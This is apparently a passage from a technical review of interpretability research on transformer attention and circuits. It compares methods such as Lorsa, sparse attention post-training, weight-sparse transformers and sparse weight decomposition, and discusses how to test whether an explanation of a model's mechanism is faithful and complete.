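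On automated tests of interpretability in Pythia, Lorsa heads did about as well as attention-output SAE features. They scored higher in six comparisons and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. More than half of the Lorsa heads were inactive, which wastes most of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces part of this problem to how training starts. An attention head's output occupies only a small part of the residual stream, but random starting weights aren't restricted to that part. The paper also tested starting each group of Lorsa heads with the query and key weights of one original head, and in the directions that head uses. This left far fewer Lorsa heads inactive and improved the reconstruction.

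Lorsa has its own QK circuits, so we can explain in terms of features why a Lorsa head attends to a token. But Lorsa is trained only to match the original layer's output, so the explanation may not apply to the original layer, which could produce the same output while attending to different tokens. For example, if tokens A and B contain the same information, a head can copy it from either one.

An experiment on starting weights suggests that this concern is real. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when trained from random QK weights, 11.2% when trained from the original QK weights, and 12.4% when the original QK weights were held fixed. Learning new QK circuits therefore improved the fit by only about one percentage point. The researchers conclude that Lorsa learns something the original QK weights don't contain, but the improvement could also mean that Lorsa attends in ways the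 original model does not. We would have to compare the attention patterns directly to find out.

### Complete replacement models

Lorsa comes from OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University in Shanghai. The team then combined Lorsa with transcoders, so that sparse units replace both the attention layers and the MLP layers. They call the result a complete replacement model. This step is dated February 2026 in the news list for *Llamascopium*, the team's software library.

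*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public version for Qwen3-1.7B. Users can generate an attribution graph in which some nodes are transcoder features and others are Lorsa heads. Selecting a Lorsa node also shows the query features, key features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

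Unlike a frozen-attention graph, this kind of graph includes an explanation of the attention weights. But as with Lorsa alone, the original model may attend for different reasons, and the transcoders can also introduce errors.

The methods differ most in where their attention patterns come from:

| Method | What it learns | Source of the attention pattern | Can it explain the original pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
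| Attention-output SAE | Features of what a layer writes | Original model | No |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features and a mixture of heads for each | Original model | No |
| Value SAE | Features of the heads' value vectors | Original model | No |
| QK diagonalisation | One-to-one pairs of query and key features | Learned to match the original | Yes in principle, but the fit was poor |
| GPT-2 query and key dictionaries | Features and a table of their interactions | Learned to match the original | Partly, in three layers of a small model |
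| Lorsa | Many narrow heads with new QK circuits | Learned to match only the layer's output | Only if it attends as the original does |
| Complete replacement model | Lorsa heads and transcoder features | Same as Lorsa | Same as Lorsa |

In attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa, each unit writes in a single direction. This suits the line-width head, because the units can separate its three behaviours, but it doesn't suit general copying. A head that can copy any word would become thousands of units, such as "induction for 'you'" and "induction for last names". Luger and colleagues argue that behaviours like general copying may be easier to understand as single units. In Lorsa and complete replacement models, the QK side of each unit still has many dimensions, so a Lorsa head can be as hard to explain as an original attention head.

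### Does attention superposition occur in real language models?

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for attention superposition is. Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in 2025 and said they had become more confident that it occurs within and across layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* also presents evidence for it. In May 2026, however, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect it exists but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn and Luger co-wrote both Anthropic publications, so the two assessments come from overlapping teams.

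Part of the difference is in what counts as evidence. The 2025 results are statistical and show that dictionaries work better when their features can use several heads. Luger and colleagues want a specific behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when we look at several together. They don't count the heads that handle line breaks in Haiku, because each makes sense by itself, even though the heads cooperate on a complex task.

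The Lorsa results mostly show that several heads contribute to one unit. The researchers estimated how much each original head in Pythia contributed to each Lorsa head. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter came from two, and the rest came from three or more. These figures are from the appendix and conflict with the main text, which says about 25% of Lorsa heads involve several original heads. The count also depends on the researchers' 90% cutoff. A Lorsa head that gets 85% of its output from one original head counts as involving at least two.

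Their detailed example doesn't meet the stricter standard either. The Lorsa head for "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, but both are induction heads, so someone studying either one alone would probably have recognised what it was doing.

OpenMOSS also lists a 2024 finding of attention superposition "in the wild", but that finding is about Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. It therefore doesn't contradict the statement about language models.

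Luger and colleagues suggest that a behaviour might also be hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to have a different, clear function when it is strongly active. Studies that start from the examples that activate a head most strongly would miss such a behaviour. Researchers could compare a confirmed case with toy models of attention superposition, which may not resemble what happens in real heads.

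The evidence so far supports the claim that many behaviours involve several heads. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment on Haiku, for example, the researchers had to steer many heads to change the answer. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that we would misunderstand those heads if we studied them separately.

If several heads do similar things for similar reasons, we can use QK attribution to explain one and check whether the explanation holds for the rest. But if they are like the two heads that together move information only from A, accurately explaining each head's attention would still not explain what the heads do together.

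## Does making the model sparser make its circuits easier to explain?

The methods so far take a trained model as it is and look for parts we can interpret. If a behaviour is spread over forty attention heads, the explanation has to cover all of them. Some researchers have instead changed the model, or rewritten its weights, so that fewer connections matter. The resulting circuits are smaller, but they may not describe the original model.

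### Removing attention connections after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models to use as few attention connections as possible. A connection here is one head's link from a source position to a destination position (the paper calls it a key-query pair). A softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so they added a gate to each connection:

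probability that gate(t, s) is open = sigmoid(q_t · k_s)

head's weighted values at t = Σ_s gate(t, s) × A_ts × v_s

A gate is either 1 or 0, and a closed gate blocks the connection completely. The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so training can start from the original weights. It then solves this problem:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

Training minimizes the number of open gates plus λ × (loss − τ), where τ is the target loss. The weight λ rises while the loss is above τ and falls while it is below, so training removes connections until removing more would push the loss above the target.

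| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left | Training text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 64 tokens |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 512 tokens |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The paper describes this as keeping the original loss, which slightly overstates the result, because OLMo's loss rose by 0.04, meaning that it typically gives the correct next token about 4% less probability. Still, this is a small increase given that more than 99% of the connections were removed, and OLMo kept most of its performance on a set of benchmarks. Draye and colleagues leave open how well the method would work on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

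The gates make one part of attention easier to explain. Whether a gate opens depends only on its own query-key product, so we can split that product into feature pairs without comparing positions. But the softmax still includes positions whose gates are closed, so raising a closed position's score reduces what the head passes on from the open positions.

### Fewer heads behind each edge

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked heads by how much the answer changed when they swapped in each head's activation from a prompt with a different answer. They then kept only as many of the top heads as they needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt where GPT-2 has to copy a string of letters, this took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all the tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4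 to 97 times fewer connections.

The sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original in only one case, when the team averaged the rankings over many prompts for a task about choosing a later year. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different prompts. If so, sparsity made each prompt easier to explain but made the task as a whole harder to explain.

The team also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs. They measured a head's share of an edge as the edge's full effect minus the effect that remains when the head is blocked. This works even for chains of heads, although a path through two heads counts towards both. Skipping closed gates, which contribute exactly zero, cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes. On average, reaching 90% of an edge's total attribution took 16.1 times fewer connections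 and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model.

In the graph for 'The opposite of "large" is', features for "large" connect directly to the output "small". Five heads account for 80% of this effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads, the team could trace what shaped their queries and keys. Features for "opposite" and "large" contributed most to the keys, while features for bracketed tokens contributed most to the queries.

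Draye and colleagues say this agrees with the antonym case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the match is only partial because the "opposite" features in Haiku acted on the query side. The difference could come from the model, the prompt or the sparsity training, and tracing the forty-odd heads in the original GPT-2 would help show which.

### Training with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new GPT-2-style transformers on Python code, with almost every weight held at zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, typically over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

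To test the models, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while holding the loss on the task at 0.15. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. The mask fixed every other node at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with a similar overall loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

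The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value.
3. The last token always produces the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

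This explains where the head attends and what it copies, and traces both back to the token embeddings. The explanation uses the model's own weights, so it has no error nodes or frozen attention patterns.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error by raising the average. Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and confirmed them in the full model. This is good evidence for the explanation because the errors occur on inputs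 the researchers did not use to find the circuit.

These are among the easiest cases. The team chose the three tasks because they seemed simple, and a researcher spent about a day on each. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections, and the task uses 9 of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the team doubts that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

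*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights have a meaning beyond one task, since the same weight can be part of many circuits. It tests one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its checks for interpretability, far more than in the dense ones. This makes it less likely that the readable circuits result from how the researchers chose their tasks.

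However, Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect models of this kind to become as capable as frontier models.

### Rewriting the weights of an existing model

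Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model. Their method, SWD, approximates an existing weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For an input vector h, the output becomes

output ≈ Σ_i z_i b_i, where z_i = a_i · h

Each unit i reads from the few inputs where a_i is nonzero and writes to the few outputs where b_i is nonzero. The fitting procedure limits the total number of nonzero entries and minimises the error in the matrix's output on a sample of real activations.

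In the main tests, the team replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared SWD with transcoders that had about the same effect on the model's loss. SWD needed less than 1% as much data. On tasks such as indirect object identification (IOI), its circuits matched the transcoders' sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections.

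The connection counts favour SWD partly by construction. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a transcoder feature with no zero weights has 3,840 connections. In one test, reproducing the full preference for a later year took 184,320 connections with a transcoder, or 48 features. SWD needed 12,303 connections at a setting where its units average 768, which is equivalent to about 16 average units. The 15-fold advantage combines a factor of five from units with fewer connections and a factor of three from using fewer units. This SWD setting also raised the model's loss by 0.008, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder. At a setting where its loss was similar to the transcoder's, SWD still used substantially fewer connections, but its units averaged twice as many as at the first setting.

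A short list of connections may also be hard to interpret. SWD units write to individual coordinates of the residual stream, which may not mean anything in an ordinary dense model. Transcoder features have more connections, but each feature is active on few inputs, so it is easier to label from examples.

SWD also leaves the MLP's nonlinearity between the two matrices, so one unit's effect through the layer can still depend on the other units. Transcoders avoid this problem. Yan and colleagues measured these interactions and found them widespread but mostly moderate. When they replaced a whole MLP layer, as transcoders normally do, SWD often needed fewer connections to reach the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive on several measures of sufficiency and on the number of units.

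Unlike transcoders, SWD also applies to query and key matrices. It can therefore split an attention score into pairs of units, as QK attribution splits it into pairs of features. On the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked", one pair in a GPT-2 head lowered the score of "When" and raised the scores of most later words. Removing that pair's query unit moved attention to "When", changing one attention weight by 0.775. The team picked this example as the clearest of 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and pair, and didn't say what the unit represents.

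### Is the explained model still the same model?

A correct explanation of a sparse model can be wrong about the original model. In one version of the "Captain Reyes" example, two heads copy the same rank tag and a neuron averages the copies. A penalty on connections would favour closing one head's gate and doubling the neuron's weight on the other, because the output stays the same. Removing the remaining head from the sparse model then switches the officer feature off, whereas removing that head from the original only halves the feature's activation.

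Draye and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their sparse model starts from the original's weights and predicts text almost as well, and they found it helpful to add a training term that keeps its outputs close to the original's. But this evidence concerns outputs, which would also match in the "Captain Reyes" case. In their own toy experiment, two small models learned to add two-digit numbers correctly using very different mechanisms. The ordinary model spread information across all positions, while the other, trained with a penalty on connections, attended to the relevant digits and then to the carry when it needed one. The fall from 61 heads to 9 on the copying prompt could mean that 52 heads were redundant, or that training moved their functions to other parts of the model. Removing the same nine heads from the original GPT-2 would be a simple first check.

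Gao and colleagues offer more direct evidence that sparse and dense models may share a mechanism. On very long lists, dense models of similar ability also close too few brackets, as expected from the sparse circuit. However, other mechanisms that average over the text could fail in the same way.

They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. Training included passes in which one model computed the early layers and the other computed the rest. They then changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

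Like other steering experiments, these tests don't show how the dense model computed the quote type, or whether its heads attend to the opening mark for the same reason. The mixed passes push the two models somewhat toward computing similar things at each layer, but the team calls the results preliminary.

SWD stays closest to the original model when it replaces only one matrix, because everything else is unchanged. Even then, at the sparser setting in GPT-2, the product AB differs from W by about 41%, although the loss rises by less than 0.01. The errors are mostly in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, but unusual inputs might use them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that matching the loss doesn't guarantee that the two models agree on every input, and that different settings can produce different units. They also score each circuit against the rewritten model, so a high score doesn't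 show that the circuit works the same way in the original.

Errors build up as SWD replaces more of the model. With all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small rewritten, the loss was 3.90, and lowering it to 3.44 required fine-tuning the nonzero entries. The result was about as good as a weight-sparse model trained from scratch on 140 times as much text, but fine-tuning brings back the worry that training has changed the mechanism.

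The objection no longer applies if people use the sparse model itself, since the explanation then only has to describe that model. Sparse attention seems practical for this at 7 billion parameters, but it leaves the MLP layers dense. Weight-sparse training simplifies both the attention and MLP layers, but it currently takes too much compute to use for large models.

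## What must a complete account of a feature contain, and how is it tested?

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still describe the wrong mechanism, so each part of it needs a test that it could fail. Suppose we want to explain why one feature, the target, is active at one position in a prompt. A complete account has to give:

1. The earlier features that feed the target. This part fails if removing a listed feature doesn't change the target by about the predicted amount, or if removing an unlisted one changes it a lot.
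2. The attention heads that carried those features from other positions. It fails if we block the listed heads and most of the contribution still arrives.
3. The reason those heads preferred these positions to others. It fails if we remove the features that supposedly attracted the heads, let the softmax redistribute the attention, and the heads still attend to the same positions.
4. The inactive or suppressed features that mattered. It fails if we remove something that the account treats as irrelevant, and a silent feature then switches on and changes the target.
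5. The amount of unexplained error. It fails if replacing the error with its average over other text changes the target more than the account allows.
6. Correct predictions under intervention. The account fails if we change several parts of the model, leave attention free to respond, and the target doesn't change as predicted.
7. The range of prompts that it covers. It fails if a prompt inside that range contradicts it, as when the line-width head in Haiku turned out to handle years only up to 1986.

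The scores that researchers usually report for attribution graphs measure only the unexplained error.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores, each from 0 to 1, that measure how much of an attribution graph consists of features rather than error nodes.

The completeness score measures what share of each node's direct input comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. It is the average of these shares across nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

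The replacement score looks at whole paths. It is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens without meeting an error node. With the influence matrix B that researchers use for pruning, it is

replacement score = Σ_e B(output, e)

where the sum runs over the token embeddings e. Every path starts at either a token or an error node, so the rest of the influence starts at error nodes.

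The replacement score is usually much lower than the completeness score because errors compound along a path. Suppose a graph is a single chain of five nodes, and each node gets 90% of its input from the node before it (or from a token, for the first node) and 10% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.90, whatever the chain's length. The replacement score is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Longer paths lower the replacement score even if each step is equally good. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders, which tend to produce longer paths, had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

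*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent values for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts. It compares four CLTs that differ in how they choose which features to activate. The paper's own method activates the 360 strongest features for each token from all 36 layers combined, while Per-Layer TopK activates the ten strongest in each layer.

| CLT | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
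|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best of these graphs, almost 40% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. A better replacement score also doesn't require better reconstruction. The JumpReLU CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs worst but has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

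A perfect replacement score also doesn't require understanding the model, since a graph made of all its MLP neurons scores 1.0 before anyone has interpreted them. The pruned graphs that people read are less complete than the full graphs, because pruned nodes count as errors. For the acronym graph, switching from light to default pruning lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

Neither score measures how well a graph explains why heads attended where they did. Both are calculated from the graph's edges, which contain the attention weights as fixed numbers. For example, if a graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt had only one edge, from the token "Sally" to the output "Sally", both scores would be 1 because the graph would have no error nodes. But it wouldn't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of another word, and adding that explanation wouldn't raise the scores.

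The choice of test prompts makes this gap harder to notice. To avoid trivial predictions, Zhuo and colleagues excluded every prompt that already contained the correct next token. That rules out the "Aunt Sally" prompt and other simple cases of copying, where the attention pattern matters most.

### Reconstruction, behaviour and mechanism

We can compare a replacement with the original model by activations, outputs or mechanism, and a close match on one doesn't guarantee a close match on the others.

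Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, yet it matched the model's top prediction on only half of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The third comparison tests whether the replacement reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original, which Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They point out that even a CLT with zero error on its training text could have learned a different function. Suppose two inputs, x_1 and x_2, are always equal in the training text. If the model computes y = x_1 and the replacement computes y = x_2, all activations and outputs match. We can see the difference only by changing one input and not the other.

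Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to an earlier feature in the original 18-layer model and in the local replacement model that an attribution graph describes, which has its errors added back and its attention patterns frozen. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, relative to their squared length.

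The match got much worse over later layers. The directions of the changes drifted apart gradually, but their sizes could end up completely wrong. The researchers suspect this is partly because the replacement model doesn't recompute the normalisation factors. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

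In a second test, they removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much this changed later features. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is good evidence that the graphs can show which features affect each other most. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large.

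Both tests kept the original model's attention patterns fixed, so they could not reveal an error about why a head attends somewhere.

The experiments in individual case studies are even easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effects, and chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation to change the output.

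The study of addition shows how much harder it is to predict an exact result. Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95. Suppressing features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added the 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports a separate pathway for the last digit, but we can't yet predict how interfering with that pathway will change its output.

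### Do transcoders copy the MLP's own mechanism?

We can also compare mechanisms without choosing a particular intervention, by comparing Jacobians. An MLP layer's Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on each output. In the example with equal inputs, the Jacobians are (1, 0) for the model and (0, 1) for the replacement, so their cosine similarity is 0 even though the outputs always match.

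Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied this test to a transcoder for a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Some of the transcoder's features, which they call neuron features, have encoder and decoder vectors that both closely match a single MLP neuron. These features alone scored about as well as the whole transcoder, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

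Another test is whether the same features appear when a transcoder is retrained from different random weights. In one transcoder with about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. If a feature appears in one run and not in the next, an explanation built on it may depend on the random seed as well as on the model.

A sparse version of the original model kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and used a trained linear map to correct the result. It predicted the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs worse. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without making the model's behaviour easier to reproduce.

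The other features may still be useful despite these results. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that represent particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never were. We don't know whether the model uses such features. The Jacobian is also a demanding test, because it covers every direction in which the input could change, including those that rarely vary in real text. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions, and most of their evidence is about per-layer transcoders.

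The interpretability company Goodfire tested CLTs on a mechanism that other researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 small tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Certain MLP neurons together promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of them active per token. It predicted 59% of tokens correctly by the paper's measure, similar to Anthropic's result. The attribution graph led to features clearly connected to the task, including some active just before the largest number in a sequence.

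However, when the team varied the starting year, some features did not respond as expected. One promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and promoted endings from about 10 to 30.

No single feature could carry out the whole comparison. A CLT feature's total output is always a multiple of one fixed vector, so the year at which it switches from suppressing years to promoting them can't change with the starting year. Single neurons have the same limitation. To compare years in general, a model needs different units to be active for different starting years, and the narrow feature for 1706 to 1714 could be one of them.

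Goodfire selected features from a graph for 1711 alone, so features for other starting years would not have appeared. We would need to examine the whole set of features to learn whether the CLT compares years in the same way as the neurons. The replication does show that researchers can use CLTs to find relevant features without specifying them in advance, which is a weaker result than recovering the known mechanism.

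### Inactive features and inhibition

Attribution graphs normally contain only active features, but a feature can also matter because something kept it inactive. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku's features for familiar names suppress its "can't answer" features. If we ask about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature is active when its input is above 0. It receives 1.5 from any question about a person, and −2 from a feature for well-known names. For Michael Jordan, the total is −0.5, so the feature is inactive. The graph therefore leaves out both the feature and the −2 that turned it off. For an invented name, the total is 1.5 and the feature is active.

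To find suppressed features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active for at least one of the two names. This works well when we can guess which contrast matters. When we can't, they suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on. This would miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because it would stay inactive when only one of them was removed.

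Looking at the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers often filter out chance connections by discarding pairs of features that are never active together. But a feature that always silences another is never active with it, so the filter would discard the −2 in our example, which is the connection we need.

The same problem affects explanations of attention. A head may attend to one position because a competing position lacks a feature that would have drawn the head's attention. A list of the feature pairs active at the attended position would not include the missing feature.

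### When removing one cause changes nothing

Even active causes can be hard to find by removing them one at a time. Suppose heads H1 and H2 each write a signal of strength 1, and the target feature is

target = min(1, h_1 + h_2)

With both signals present, the target is 1. It stays at 1 if we remove either H1 or H2 alone, and falls to 0 only when we remove both. Single removals would suggest that neither head matters, although they are the target's only causes. Local gradients would give the same wrong answer, because a small change in either signal has no effect while their sum is 2.

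Chen, Zhu and colleagues call this an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They distinguish it from an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and an ADDER gate, where each input adds to the total. The table shows the target's value for two inputs.

| Gate | Both present | One removed | Neither present | One restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
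| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Restoring a signal can reveal an effect that removing it does not. When H1 and H2 are both missing, restoring either one raises the target from 0 to 1. Restoring can also miss effects that removal would detect, because restoring only one input of an AND gate changes nothing.

Most automatic methods for finding circuits work by removing parts of the model. A method that tries removing H1 first will discard it, because the target doesn't change, and then keep H2, because removing both would switch off the target. If it tries H2 first, it will keep H1 instead. Either circuit reproduces the target perfectly but leaves out half of its causes. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour includes every input to its AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate.

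One way to look for OR gates is to remove every combination of parts, but 100 candidate parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Chen and colleagues instead run one search that removes signals and another that restores them. They classify a connection as part of an OR gate if only the restoring search finds it, an AND gate if only the removing search finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do.

They checked this classification in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). Removing one connection of an OR gate had little effect on the output. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The classification depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size, though. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, ADDER gates can look like AND or OR gates.

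An attribution graph would include both H1 and H2, because both contributed on the prompt, but its edges wouldn't show that either head alone is enough. It would also leave out backup heads like the ones that may have compensated in the "Aunt Sally" case.

### Does a circuit hold beyond one prompt?

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and the features in it may be too specific to describe others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became less general as the CLT became larger. A larger dictionary can therefore make the graph for each prompt more complete but make it harder to find one explanation for all the prompts.

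Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how well circuits generalise, using six tasks and five models. For each prompt, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as its circuit. A task's circuit then consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They measured two properties:

- Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
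- Specificity is how much more a task's accuracy falls when they remove its own circuit than when they remove the circuits of other tasks.

The ranges below cover two attribution methods.

| Units | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 78–89% | 0.7–5.4 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 4–5% | 27–29 percentage points |

Circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers were similar across prompts, but also across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, one method found 17 units in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Removing such units harms the model's performance on almost everything, so we learn little about how the model does a task by showing that the task needs them. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but changed from prompt to prompt.

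SAE features did not solve this problem in Gemma-2-2B, where circuits made of features were about as specific as circuits made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

For heads and MLP layers, the choice of attribution method also affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

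A model may have a general mechanism even when consistency is low. For example, it could use different neurons for "Captain" and "Major" but follow the same rule with both. It could also use different mechanisms for similar prompts, as ACC++ found when the order of two names changed. A list of units can't distinguish these cases. A better test is to write down the rule, use it to predict which features will be active on new prompts and what removing them will do, and check the predictions.

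### Compact proofs

Tests on new prompts can miss exceptions, however many we run. A compact proof is a much stricter standard. It uses an explanation of a model to guarantee the model's performance on every possible input without running the model on each one. The better the explanation, the more cases the proof can cover at once.

A one-layer, attention-only model that reads ten-token texts with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possible inputs, too many to check. But if we ignore position, each attention score depends only on the destination token and the source token. We can compute the scores of all 2.5 billion pairs of tokens and use them to prove something about every text.

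Suppose these scores show that the right source token always beats each of the nine others by at least 5. The softmax then gives it a weight of at least

1 / (1 + 9e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.94

This is a guarantee for all the texts that the condition covers, and it includes the competition between positions that attribution graphs leave out.

Now suppose our explanation covers only part of each score, and the unexplained part could raise or lower any score by up to 2. In the worst case, the right token's score falls by 2 and the others rise by 2, which leaves a gap of 1. The guaranteed weight is only 1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 0.23. On real text the errors might mostly cancel, and the weight might stay close to 0.94, but we can't assume this in the proof.

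Such worst cases build up across the layers of a model. An SAE or CLT with an average error of 10% or 20% may have no useful limit on its error for unusual inputs, so the guarantee for a large language model could easily be worthless. Compact proofs are therefore more useful as a standard for small models than as a practical test for features in Haiku. They also show how much an explanation of typical behaviour leaves unexplained.

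### Is a complete account necessary?

Ameisen and colleagues make a good case for accepting a less complete account. They mostly use attribution graphs to form hypotheses about specific mechanisms, such as one feature activating another, and then test those hypotheses separately. They chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a maths problem. They also argue that a mechanism can be worth finding even if the model could do without it, since several mechanisms often contribute to the same result.

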